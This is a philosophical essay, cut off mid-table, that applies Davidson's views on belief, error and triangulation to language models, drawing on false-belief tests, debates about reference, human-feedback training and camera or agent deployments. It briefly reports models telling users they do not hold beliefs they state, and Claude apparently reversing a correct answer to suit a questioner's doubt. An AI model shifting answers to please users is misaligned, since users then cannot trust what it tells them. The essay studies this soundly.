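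To pass these tests, a model only has to answer a question about a story. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan and act to bring about beliefs in others. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the false-belief tasks and people in about 55 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 48 per cent, which is not significantly different from the human rate, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. These successes are harder to explain by a memorised ending, because the model has to use what someone else will believe to decide what to do. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, so these results may understate what models can do now.

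### The user who is wrong

A model can predict where Alice will look without interacting with her. Models do interact with their users, and they have been much worse at acknowledging that a user believes something false.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can tell apart what is true, what someone knows and what someone believes. Their extended version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. They based the questions on 1,000 sentences about subjects such as history and medicine, and changed details in half of them to make them false. In one set of questions, a user says that she believes something and then asks, "Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand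 truth*, GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time for true beliefs and 64.4 per cent of the time for false ones. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

The models did much better with beliefs that belonged to somebody else. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the average drop in performance when a belief was false instead of true:

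| Whose belief | Models older than GPT-4o | GPT-4o and newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ("I believe that ...") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Someone else's ("Mary believes that ...") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

So the newer models can attribute false beliefs, but they do so less reliably when the believer is the user. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that training for accuracy and helpfulness has made models prone to correct people. James Zou, the senior author, gives the example of a user who believes that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains. A model may answer that she doesn't really believe this.

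Whether such an answer suggests that the model fails Davidson's condition depends on its wording. If the model tells the user that people use much more of their brains than that, it is disagreeing with her, which by Davidson's account uses the concept of a false belief, although it doesn't answer her question. If the model tells her that she doesn't believe the claim, it fails to use the contrast between what she believes and what is true, because it has answered a question about her beliefs as though it were a question about brains.

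If you ask yourself whether you believe that it is raining, you normally answer by considering whether it is raining. So a model that answers "Do I believe that?" by checking the facts is doing what would make sense if "I" referred to the model. This is only a guess about the cause, but it would help explain why the same models have so little trouble with questions about Mary's beliefs.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the researchers asked "Do I really believe" instead of "Do I believe", the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent. They take drops like this as a sign that models may rely on superficial patterns, though "really" invites doubt in ordinary English, and a person might hesitate too. Their results on knowledge are stronger evidence against the models having the concept. Nobody can know something false, but when a user claimed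 to know a falsehood, most models checked the statement or rejected it without pointing out that the claim contradicts itself. On Ludwig's account of Davidson, the concept of objectivity belongs to a network of concepts that also includes belief, truth, falsity, evidence and error. A model that is nearly perfect on "Mary believes" but unreliable on "I know" has, at best, an uneven grasp of these concepts.

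Many of the models in this study are now old. GPT-4o, for example, dates from May 2024. A developer could probably remove the habit of correcting users by rewarding a different kind of answer. If that worked, it would suggest that the habit had been hiding an ability the models already had, as their results with Mary also suggest.

### Taking back an answer

Davidson's example of using the concept of belief, the missing coin, was about his own mistake. The closest case in these experiments is an exchange de Haan and colleagues had with Claude when its written reasoning was switched off. They told it about Jake, who puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. They asked what Jake believes is in the box, and Claude answered Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude changed its answer.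 It said Jake would believe the box contained toys, because he had just put them there and written the false label himself.

These are good reasons for thinking the first answer was wrong, not merely for giving a different one. But the researchers had given Claude no new evidence. They had only asked for an explanation, and the reply began by saying they were right to question the answer. Since people's ratings shape a model's replies, Claude could have learned that a follow-up question often means the user is dissatisfied. If so, it changed its answer because the user seemed to doubt it, and added reasons to fit.

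A researcher could test this by asking "Why?" after right answers as often as after wrong ones, and by offering bad evidence as well as good. A model that understands error should give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The scoring that de Haan and colleagues used could not show this difference. A model could earn one of the two points for admitting an error with a proper explanation, whether it had moved towards the right answer or away from it. This scoring was reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out how reliably models reach the right answer.

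The reasons a model writes out are not a reliable guide either. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logic of a written chain of reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models performed better after training on chains of reasoning that made no sense. A person who gave excellent reasons for changing her mind, but would also have changed it for terrible ones, would not seem to have noticed a mistake.

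It is also unclear what changes when a model takes back an answer. When Davidson finds his pocket empty, he stops believing that there is a coin in it, and he will not believe it again an hour later without a new reason. In most products, a correction changes only the text of the conversation. If the researchers had told the story of Jake again in a new conversation, Claude might have repeated its first answer. Before saying that the model had given up a false belief, we would have to find a belief that it held from one conversation to the next.

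### Being sure and being right

Someone who understands that she may be wrong can be more or less confident in what she says. A speaker is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that about 70 per cent of the statements she makes with 70 per cent confidence are true. A well-calibrated model's confidence would reflect its risk of error, so calibration seems to be good evidence that the model has the concept of a false belief.

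Calibration is useful in a chatbot, but it isn't the same as understanding that a belief can be false, which is what Davidson required. A simple formula that turns barometer readings into a percentage chance of rain might be almost perfectly calibrated, but nobody would say the formula understands that a forecast can be wrong. And many people who understand this very well are still overconfident.

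There is also no agreed way to find out how confident a model is. Millière and Buckner summarise an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that all three main methods are unreliable. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, but the answer is more generated text, produced partly by chance. Or she can ask the same question many times and count how often she gets each answer, but the count depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If she sets it to zero, she will get much the same answer every time, even though the model is no more confident in it.

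The third method is to read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word. But these are probabilities of words, whereas confidence is in a claim. A model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so the probability of any one of these is not the model's confidence that Paris is the capital. Keeling and Street think there is no good way to work out that confidence from the word probabilities.

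Karla's interpreter would probably start with what she does when she is unsure, such as whether she goes to the door to check for rain before covering the wood, rather than with numbers. He could look for something similar in a model that can search the web. If it looks up the departure time of a flight from Turin before answering but doesn't look up which day comes after Tuesday, it is at least behaving as though it might be wrong about the flight but not the day. A developer could also have trained it to look up all departure times, so the interpreter would want to see whether it still looks up some answers and not others when the questions are of an unfamiliar kind.

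### What would passing show?

Even if a model did all of this without a mistake, a critic could say that it had learned how people write about beliefs, which is not the same as having the concept of belief. Some of the evidence fits this objection fairly well. Trott and colleagues found that models are more likely to attribute a false belief when a passage ends "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ends "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" when a claim is doubtful or false, so a model could learn the connection from word patterns alone. GPT-5's reasoning about Alice's violin is even more suggestive. When researchers asked it to predict how people would answer, 46 to 62 per cent of its chains of reasoning mentioned research findings, such as that 80 to 90 per cent of people choose the original container. A model that recalled these findings could predict the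 answers without reasoning much about what Alice believes.

The violin result is weaker evidence than it seems, because consulting research is a sensible way to predict how people will behave. The word "thinks" has the same effect on people as on models, and its size in people falls in the middle of the models' range. If people also learn this effect from language, it can't show that models lack a concept that people have.

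The fact that a model learned about beliefs from text is also weak evidence that it lacks the concept. Children seem to learn about beliefs partly from the way people talk, and Trott and colleagues cite studies that link exposure to language with reasoning about mental states. Davidson thought that nobody has the concept of belief without a language. Millière and Buckner add that it is a fallacy to infer that a model does nothing but predict text just because developers trained it to do that.

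A few mistakes don't settle the matter either. In the violin story, people gave the right container a probability of only 59 to 71 per cent, apparently because they knew where the violin really was. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that people make all sorts of reasoning errors without anyone concluding that they can't think. But they also see a problem with relying on the tests. We have some idea of what the Smarties test measures in a child, because we know from our own experience what it is like to distinguish someone else's belief from our own. When a model passes, we don't know how much of its success comes from the relations between the words in the question and the words in the answer.

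To go further, the critic has to say what using the concept involves besides giving the right answers. In "Rational Animals," Davidson asked what would show that a creature has command of the contrast between what it believes and what is so, and he answered, "Clearly linguistic communication suffices."

A model has more use for the concept of a false belief in a conversation than in a story. Suppose a user writes that she is in Turin, looking at the Arno. The river in Turin is the Po, and the Arno runs through Florence. She may be wrong about which river she is looking at, or she may have typed the wrong city. If she adds that the Ponte Vecchio is in front of her, it makes more sense to conclude that she is in Florence. Karla's interpreter faced the same kind of choice on the roof. The model can learn everything it needs to know about Alice's mistake from the story, but here it has to work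 out whether the user is mistaken at all, and she can correct it if it misunderstands her.

If this is the right criterion, the tests can't decide the question on their own, because the verdict depends on whether the model is communicating with its users when it answers. If it is, then by Davidson's account it has the concept of a false belief, and its answer about Adu's flower is the sort of slip a person might make. If it isn't, a perfect score would show only that training had given it the right dispositions, which Davidson did not count as a grasp of error.

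An ideal interpreter would decide together whether a model has the concept of objectivity and whether its exchanges are communication, just as she works out together what people mean and what they believe. The test results would be among her evidence. So although Davidson thought that nobody can communicate without the concept, we don't have to establish that the model has it before we can call its exchanges communication. On this view, the results of Suzgun and colleagues matter more than those about Adu, because a model that tells users they don't believe what they have just said they believe is hard to interpret as talking with them.

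In Ludwig's example, a woman who mistook a tree for a man had a use for the concept of error on her own. Anyone who accepts this example can decide whether language models have the concept of a false belief without asking about communication. By Ludwig's standard, the experiment to run is the one with Jake's shoe box, with good and bad evidence on both sides and no sign of which answer the researchers want.

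## Can training on text and human feedback connect a model's words to the world?

When Claude answered that Jake would expect Nike shoes in the box, de Haan and colleagues naturally took the answer to be about shoes. But a model that has learned only from text has had no contact with shoes. What makes "shoes" in its output refer to shoes, rather than being just a string of letters that often follows "Nike"?

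On Davidson's account, the people who wrote the training text had already connected their words to the world by triangulating. A farmer, for example, learned the word "cow" from people who were looking at cows with her. Later she finds a cow limping and describes it on a farming website. The model's training data include her description but not the cow, but a causal chain still runs from the cow to the farmer's eyes, to her words, to tiny changes in the model's parameters, and perhaps to text the model later generates for another farmer about lameness.

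So the model's causal history involves cows. That can't be enough by itself, since a printed timetable's causal history involves flights. Davidson allowed a speaker's history to lead back to triangulation "indirectly", and the model's history might seem to do so through the farmer. But his example of a person who learns about the moon without seeing it is someone who has dealt directly with other things, which a model that has learned only from text has never done.

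*Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025) retells Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about such a learner. A superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people who live on land. It can imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but Bender and Koller hold that it doesn't know what the word means, because it cannot connect what it hears with coconuts.

### What the words mean and what the model means

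In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which is what a community conventionally uses a word to say, from speaker meaning, which is what a particular speaker is trying to get across. The linguistic meaning of "crepuscular" is "active at dawn and dusk", although most English speakers couldn't say so. If a neighbour admiring a wolfhound says "That deerhound is beautiful", she is referring to the wolfhound even though her words refer to a deerhound.

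Showing that the word "cow" in a model's output refers to cows, as it would on a printed card, therefore doesn't show that the model refers to cows by printing it. Davidson could grant that the words have derived meaning, as he did for a machine whose programmer had supplied the meanings. Anyone who disagrees with him has to show that the model itself means something by the words.

Green thinks that Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", confused speaker meaning with the meaning of the text itself. They observed that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it and concluded that the text has no meaning. But the lack of intent counts directly only against speaker meaning.

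### Inside the model or outside it

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and things. Someone who can tell that buying a car implies buying a vehicle has some inferential semantics, even if she couldn't pick out a car.

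| What the position grants a language model | What connects its words to things |
|---|---|
| Syntax only | Nothing |
| Inferential semantics | Nothing |
| Inferential and referential semantics | A structure inside the model that matches the structure of the world |
| Inferential and referential semantics | Chains of use running from things, through human writers, to the model |
| Inferential semantics, with referential semantics for chatbots only | Feedback from people |

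Søgaard argues for a sixth position that combines inner structure with chains of use. Because his topic is semantic understanding, he groups Koch's claim that a model's words refer with claims about what models understand, which makes the view about chains look stranger than it is. He objects that, on this view, even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have semantic understanding, since it too is causally connected to its training text. This is a good objection to the claim that such a connection is enough for understanding, but Koch says only that it helps to give words their reference.

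The case for inner structure rests on how language models represent words. They use long lists of numbers, called vectors, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Researchers have found that the arrangement of these vectors in one language resembles the arrangement in another so closely that they can line the two up and extract a bilingual dictionary without using any translations. Similar methods link words with images. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only which words go together. He calls the result weak referential semantics, meaning that the words correspond to other representations of the world, if not to the world itself.

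Text evidently contains much information about how things are arranged, but that arrangement may not settle what the words are about. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. If its members produced text with the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on their text would plausibly have the same parameters as a model trained on ours.

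The case is hard to imagine if only one word changes meaning, since people who used "cow" for thunder would not write that they had milked one. But if all the meanings shifted together, the sentences could stay true, as they did when Montminy reinterpreted Robinson's "banana". The two models would then have the same inner structure, though the people they learned from were talking about different things.

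Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the case to show that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. An externalist can accept this and still hold that the two models' words differ in meaning, just as Karla and her duplicate think about different animals even though the insides of their heads are the same. On that view, the difference in meaning has to come from the people who wrote the text.

### Inheriting a name

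Koch uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's causal theory of names to explain how a model's words could get their reference from its training text. On this theory, someone gives a person a name, others pick it up, and a speaker far down the chain can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Since her claim is about Peano, her word "Peano" refers to him.

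Kripke added that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whomever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states like ours, and so no intentions. But he argues that people need the intention only because they are free to change how they use a name, and something has to keep their use the same. A model isn't free in this way, and its developers built it to use words as its training text uses them. Koch concludes that its design preserves the reference, and he extends the argument from names to many words for kinds of things.

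Green doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as the training text does. Models work with vectors derived from the statistics of a large body of text, and people don't appear to learn words this way. A sentence in the training data might also record someone describing a beach ball in front of her as red, which a model without perception cannot do. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he never claimed models and people work alike, and that developers can build something to continue a practice by quite different means. He adds that the point of Kripke's theory was that people can refer to things they couldn't recognise.

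These replies seem right. Koch faces a harder case when a user tells a chatbot that she has an aardvark called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat. The reply will concern the aardvark. The same design that made the model follow the use of the name in its training text also lets it drop that use for the length of a conversation. Koch could say that the model has joined a new chain, which starts with the user. But then we can't tell from the model's design which chain a given occurrence of the name belongs to, and we have to look at the conversation, as an interpreter would.

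Green prefers an account that doesn't rely on chains of use going back to an original naming. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili but knows which word is the noun can say "Mbwa anabweka", and her words mean that the dog barks. If dust happened to settle in the shape of those letters, it would not form words. Since models are highly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings, including words such as "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by naming anything.

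Koch objects that a phatic act also requires an intention. A cough that sounds exactly like "go" is not the word "go", even if the person coughing speaks English. So if models have no intentions, they can't perform phatic acts. But Green could use Koch's own argument to reply. If a developer's design can stand in for the intention to keep using a name as others do, there seems to be no reason it couldn't also stand in for the intention to produce English.

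Koch considers what a model's words refer to but sets aside what the model itself refers to, and Green takes no position on whether models understand or assert anything. If either argument succeeds, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, but neither argument gives Bender and Koller a reason to say that the octopus knows what coconuts are.

### Living off a public language

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks philosophers should ask whether models meet the conditions for using a language, rather than whether they meet the conditions for having contentful mental states. The conditions for using a language may be easier to meet because the language already exists.

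Grindrod adapts an account by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a community maintains a practice of using a name and a stock of information associated with it. Producers can meet the bearer of the name, recognise him and add to the stock. Consumers use the name by drawing on what producers have supplied. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and nobody thinks this stops us talking about him. Grindrod argues that models are consumers too. They can answer questions about the bearers of names, then rephrase and expand on the answers. Even early models could often tell from a sentence whether a name belonged to a person, place or organisation.

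Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later events, such as how the conversation continues, might settle which bearer an ambiguous name refers to.

The important difference between a model and a person, on this picture, is that the model is only a consumer. A person who has only read about Aristotle has still met other people, and she is a producer for the names of her friends. Davidson would object that a model has borrowed all its words, whereas he let people borrow some words so long as they had learned others through direct contact with the world. Grindrod accepts that models depend on human speakers in this way and regards this view as a sensible middle position. He can do so because he asks whether models use words meaningfully, not whether they have beliefs.

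Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains the meaning of words by the history of their use. People keep using a word or a type of sentence because this is useful to both speakers and hearers. The indicative sentence, for example, survives because it gives hearers true beliefs often enough. It has that function whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand does not produce it because of that history, but Grindrod thinks a language model does, since its training made it sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word.

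Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but still holds that its outputs can have meaning and be true or false. The paper's subtitle includes the phrases "design intention" and "derivative reference". Davidson treated the missile in a similar way. But the missile's designers wanted it to hit aeroplanes, whereas a chatbot's developers have no view about most of the things it will say. Any intention that covered a remark about lame cows would have to be very general, such as that the system should produce sentences with their ordinary meanings. Those meanings would have to come from English. The meaning of the model's words is therefore still derived, though now partly from the developers.

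### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny even this. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will agree that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined the meaning of "bat", even though her listeners had chosen a reading that made her sentence true.

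They find the same dependence in sentences with no ambiguous word. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman may be wearing the glasses, and they may belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of Malik as a five-year-old boy and false of him as a human being. They argue that every expression needs a speaker's intention, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and something has to settle which one is in use. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

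Davidson would mostly agree about people, since he too thought that speaking requires intentions. The dispute is over whether anything in a model could play the part of Sita's concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to doubt it. Models break text into fragments that often don't match meaningful units. Networks of the same type can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors marks them as standing for words. "Bat" also receives the same vector in a sentence about caves as in one about cricket.

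The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. As Grindrod explains, a model of the current type starts with one vector for each word, then repeatedly replaces it with a mixture that depends on the surrounding words. By the time the model answers, the vector for "bat" in a text about caves is quite different from the one in a text about cricket. So the cause of a model's printing "bat" does vary with the kind of bat under discussion, which is part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for. Networks of this type can also process proteins, but that proves little. Davidson didn't care whether a thinker was made of silicon or orange juice, and nerve cells carry no labels either.

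Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful. Someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, nothing settles whether "bat" here means the animal or the club, but readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer. Readers choose the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning readers supply "ersatz meaning", and they accept that people can learn a lot from it.

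Karla's interpreter chose his readings in much the same way, and Davidson didn't think he was pretending, because there was no further fact for him to miss. An interpretationist can therefore ask how ersatz meaning differs from meaning if the same reading keeps working however long the conversation lasts. With the ant, the reading would fail at once, because the ant can't say anything more about bats. But this doesn't yet show that an ideal interpreter would accept the reading for the model, since Karla's interpreter could also see that she held sentences true and that it was raining.

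Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, since it preserves the meaning Carson gave the text. They deny that a model is enough like a photocopier, because a model composes text rather than reproducing it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald had suggested that a model copies single words and assembles them in ways that are sensitive to whether people could understand the result. The English* case, which is aimed at this suggestion, shows that a model isn't sensitive to which meanings people attach to the words, but it doesn't show that the words lose those meanings when the model rearranges them. Someone who knows no Swahili but rearranges Swahili words by following their grammar may well produce a true sentence about a dog.

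### The rater and the teacher

So far the model has learned only by predicting text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), whose view Grindrod describes in detail, think human feedback adds something that prediction lacks. They hold that a state is about a thing only if it is causally or informationally linked to the thing and the system has acquired a function that concerns the world. Evolution gave frogs such a function, catching flies, so a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake.

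Text is enough to link a model to the world, as it is enough to link us to Aristotle. It is harder to show that the model has a function that concerns the world, because a model that learns by prediction succeeds when it matches the text, true or not. Suppose that in training it reaches the website that misled Lucy, and it expects "Gödel" where the author wrote "Peano". The algorithm will treat this as an error and adjust the parameters towards "Peano". If people then rate the model's answers for truth, saying "Peano" becomes the mistake. Mollo and Millière suggest that such ratings may give the model a function that concerns the world. They suggest it might also gain one from worked examples in a user's message, or by inferring the rules of a game from many records of play.

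Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a stage of training as minor as human feedback determined whether a model's words have content. Before anyone trained it on feedback, GPT-3 was already impressive enough to make people wonder whether models mean anything. But a stage of training that has a minor effect on performance can still change what counts as a mistake, and Mollo and Millière's argument depends on that change.

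Søgaard's objection is more awkward for them. Suppose a model already answers so well that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. The models before and after training are then identical, but only the second has a history of feedback. If feedback is what makes a model's words refer to things, only the second model's words refer. Søgaard finds it absurd that, when people share copies of both models online, some copies would refer to things and others wouldn't.

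Davidson accepted something just as strange about Swampman, so he couldn't reject the view for its strangeness alone. But Davidson's own past had shaped him, while in Søgaard's case the feedback leaves no trace. Mollo and Millière could answer that feedback gives a model a function only if it helps to explain why the model responds as it does. Søgaard anticipates this kind of reply and asks about two models that differ only at the hundredth decimal place of one parameter in a billion. Any view on which history matters will have trouble with such cases, and the best answer is probably that reference comes in degrees here, as Davidson thought the ability to think did in children.

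Someone who followed Davidson might compare the people who rate a model's answers with the teacher who taught a child to say "table", and the comparison is good up to a point. In both cases, a competent speaker approves or disapproves of what the learner produces, and the learner becomes more likely to produce the approved kind of thing. This works only if the learner generalises roughly as the teacher does. Since Davidson described the first stage of the child's learning in purely causal terms, it doesn't matter yet that a model may be unaware of being taught.

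But the teacher and the child were both looking at a table, whereas the rater is looking at words on a screen and the model has received the words of a question. If we trace the causes of the rater's approval and the model's answer, they first meet at the text in front of the rater. If the object is where the two lines of causes cross, as Davidson held, feedback connects the model's words to other words.

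The causal lines from the rater and the model may meet again further back. Suppose a model says that the river in Turin is the Po, and the rater crosses the Po on her way to work. The river is among the causes of both her approval and the guidebooks in the training data. If engineers diverted the river and another took its place, she would start to mark the old answer wrong, and after more training the model would give a new one. Feedback can therefore carry information about a change in the world into the model's words, just as television carried news of the flood to Ludwig's viewers. In both cases there are many other common causes along the way. For example, a guidebook that both the rater and the model have drawn on is a nearer common cause than the river.

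Most raters won't live in Turin. A rater who doesn't know the answer and doesn't look it up can judge a response only by how convincing it sounds, like a teacher who rewards a confident "table" without looking at what is there. The habit of correcting users that Suzgun and colleagues found may have begun this way, from approval of the model's answers rather than from anything the model and the raters were both attending to.

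A model also can't reply to a rater's verdict during training, whereas Davidson's child notices the teacher's response, may try again, and can later argue. Developers commonly train a second network to imitate the raters' preferences and use its scores to adjust the model, so much of the correction doesn't come from a person. Even correction by an ideal teacher wouldn't satisfy Davidson, because he thinks correction by itself only changes dispositions.

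Training on answers that a program can verify is closer to Robinson's frozen pond. If a model writes code that crashes, it has failed whether or not anyone finds the code convincing. The model can therefore be wrong about something independent of people's judgments, but nobody else is reacting to the same thing. Anyone persuaded by the pond example should consider this training at least as relevant as training on raters' approval. Verheggen would say that this training contributes nothing to meaning without a second speaker.

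### The wrong river

Suppose a model keeps writing that the Arno flows through Turin. If its words have only the meaning they inherit, "Arno" refers to the Arno and the sentence is false, just as Lucy's sentence was false of Peano. Koch, Green and Grindrod can all conclude this without knowing anything else about the model.

Suppose that the same model also writes that the Arno passes Piacenza and Cremona and reaches the Adriatic south of Venice, all of which is true of the Po. If a person said these things, we might conclude that she had mixed up the names and meant the Po. Davidson thought that a speaker can mean something different by a word than the community she learned it from does. To say that the model means the Po, we would have to treat its sentences as evidence of what it believes about a river, and we can't determine from the chain of use or the raters' approval whether we may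 do that. An interpreter standing on the bridge over the Po in Turin would want to ask the model which river she can see.

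## Does a conversation with a deployed model count as triangulation?

The interpreter on the bridge in Turin would learn little from a model that takes in only text, because the river could affect its answer only through what she typed. With a camera running she might learn more. Products built on language models differ in this way, so whether talking to one counts as triangulation depends on the product. In each case we can check for four things:

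1. The model reacts to the object.
2. The person reacts to the object.
3. Each reacts to the other's reaction to it.
4. Each can treat the other as mistaken about it.

Davidson's lionesses meet the first three, but he thought that the fourth takes language.

Quandt (2022), in *AI in society*, proposed the term "convergent cause" for the third condition. An object and one agent's response to it together cause the other agent's response, and vice versa. Quandt offered this as a measure for teams of people and machines. It comes in degrees, so researchers can use it without first deciding whether machines really think. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Quandt suspected that machines were "solitaires", which respond to a person or to an object but not to the object in light of the person's response. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner responds to dirt and to its owner's commands, but it won't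 avoid a bead because its owner winced when it sucked up the last one.

Suppose a gardener sees a striped insect at her fennel and takes it for a wasp. It is a hoverfly, a harmless fly with a wasp's colouring. Hoverflies have one pair of wings, while wasps have two. They also have short antennae and can hang almost still in the air. She tells a chatbot that she saw a wasp, and the chatbot disagrees.

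### Typing about an insect

If the chat is text only, the gardener might write, "There's a wasp on the fennel. It keeps hanging in the air in front of the flowers." The model answers that this sounds more like a hoverfly and asks her about the antennae. She is reacting to the insect, and she and the model are reacting to each other's messages, but the model is reacting only to her description of the insect. If a real wasp had been there and she had only imagined the hovering, she would have typed the same words and received much the same answer. So the first condition fails, and the third fails with it.

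The fourth condition seems to hold, since the model has disagreed with the gardener and she can disagree in return. The model based its disagreement on a mismatch in her own message, between "wasp" and "hanging in the air". Ludwig's walker used the same kind of mismatch to conclude that she had been wrong about the man on the hillside. But the walker could go and look again, whereas if the gardener now writes that she has counted four wings, the model can only take her word for it or doubt her.

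Like a model in a text-only chat, an entomologist on the telephone can't see the wasp a caller is describing, but the two are still talking about a wasp. Davidson would accept this because the entomologist learned about wasps by looking at them with other people. Quandt, drawing on Davidson, notes that a reader and a writer also depart from the original triangle because they are apart in time and place, and that the writer has to make up for this with clues in the text. So a text-only chat isn't triangulation, but that rules out thought only if the model has no earlier triangulation to draw on.

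*Тріангуляція Девідсона та штучний інтелект* (Astapova-Vyazmina 2026), an article in Ukrainian on Davidson's triangulation and AI, compares AI with Swampman and argues that without a causal history in a world it shares with people, an AI system risks remaining a "semantic zombie". Astapova-Vyazmina borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and goes from one string of characters to the next without ever reaching their meaning. The article argues that to escape this, a system would need something like senses, and would have to pick out and identify objects in the physical space it shares with people. Until then, communication with it would be an illusion that the human interpreter creates.

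Beatrice Fazi argues that a language model builds a self-contained model of "a world" rather than representing "the world". Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson to question whether that distinction makes sense, and suggests that a model's words, if they mean anything, are about the one world we all talk about. The gardener's case supports Denson's view. If "hoverfly" in the chatbot's reply belonged to some other world, the gardener and the chatbot would be talking about different things and could not disagree. But being in the same world as the insect doesn't put the model in touch with it.

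### Pointing a camera at it

The gardener now takes a photograph and uploads it. This time we can keep her words the same and change the insect. If she sends a picture of a real wasp with the same message, a model that is good at identifying insects will give a different answer, so the first condition holds.

The gardener's reaction is caused by the insect through her eyes, and the model's is caused by the insect through the lens and the image file. If she is watching the flower, the file is not among the causes of her reaction, and the nearest common cause of the two reactions is the insect. That is an improvement on feedback in training, where the nearest common cause is a text. It doesn't remove Ludwig's difficulty about his television viewers, since the insect's parents are also a common cause of both reactions. And if the gardener looks only at the picture on her phone, the picture is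 a nearer common cause than the insect.

A photograph shows one moment from one side, so if the wings are a blur, the model can't identify the insect by examining the image for longer. With a live camera, it can ask her to move closer or to wait until the insect lands. When she moves at its request, its view changes. Suppose she says, "Look at the stripes," and the model answers that both kinds of insect have stripes but this one has a single pair of wings. She then leans in to check the wings, which she had ignored. Each has changed how the other responds to the insect, which Quandt's solitaires could not do. The exchange also bears on Verheggen's question about which aspect of a cause a word concerns, because she and the model have agreed to go by wings rather than stripes.

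The philosopher Tyler Burge would say that the first step does not need the gardener. According to Quandt, Burge holds that perception picks out objects without any help from language, and cites perceptual psychology as support. On this view, how a model with a camera processes images would determine whether it is responding to an insect and not just to patterns of light. For example, we could check whether it keeps treating the insect as one thing as the insect turns and passes into shade. Quandt answers that perception alone cannot be true or false, because truth and falsity require a standard outside the perceiver. Both could be right, since Burge's point is about what the model reacts to and Quandt's is about whether it can be mistaken.

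### Acting and checking

A robot could catch the insect in a jar and count its wings, which would give it a check that didn't depend on the gardener, like the one Robinson had when his stone bounced off the frozen pond. The gardener could also see what the robot was attending to, because its camera would follow the insect from flower to flower. Davidson wanted this when he moved the machine in Turing's test into plain view.

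Few gardeners have such a robot, but many programmers already work with software agents, which are models that can open files and run code. Suppose a programmer and an agent disagree about whether a piece of code mishandles leap years. The agent runs it with the date 29 February, and it crashes. The programmer sees the crash too, and it would have happened whatever either of them believed. The code is a public object that both can examine, change and test. Astapova-Vyazmina asks for objects in physical space, but Davidson's argument needs only an object that causes reactions in both parties and that either can be wrong about. The best example of a triangle that includes a present-day model may therefore be one in which the shared object is not physical.

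A triangle of this kind would at most help to fix the meaning of the agent's words for code. Verheggen allows that a speaker can learn further words by explanation, but it would take a lot of explanation to get from words like "leap year" to words like "wasp".

| | Text only | One photograph | Live camera | Robot, or agent on shared files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reacts to the object | No, only to a description | Yes, to one view | Yes, as it changes | Yes, and can act on it |
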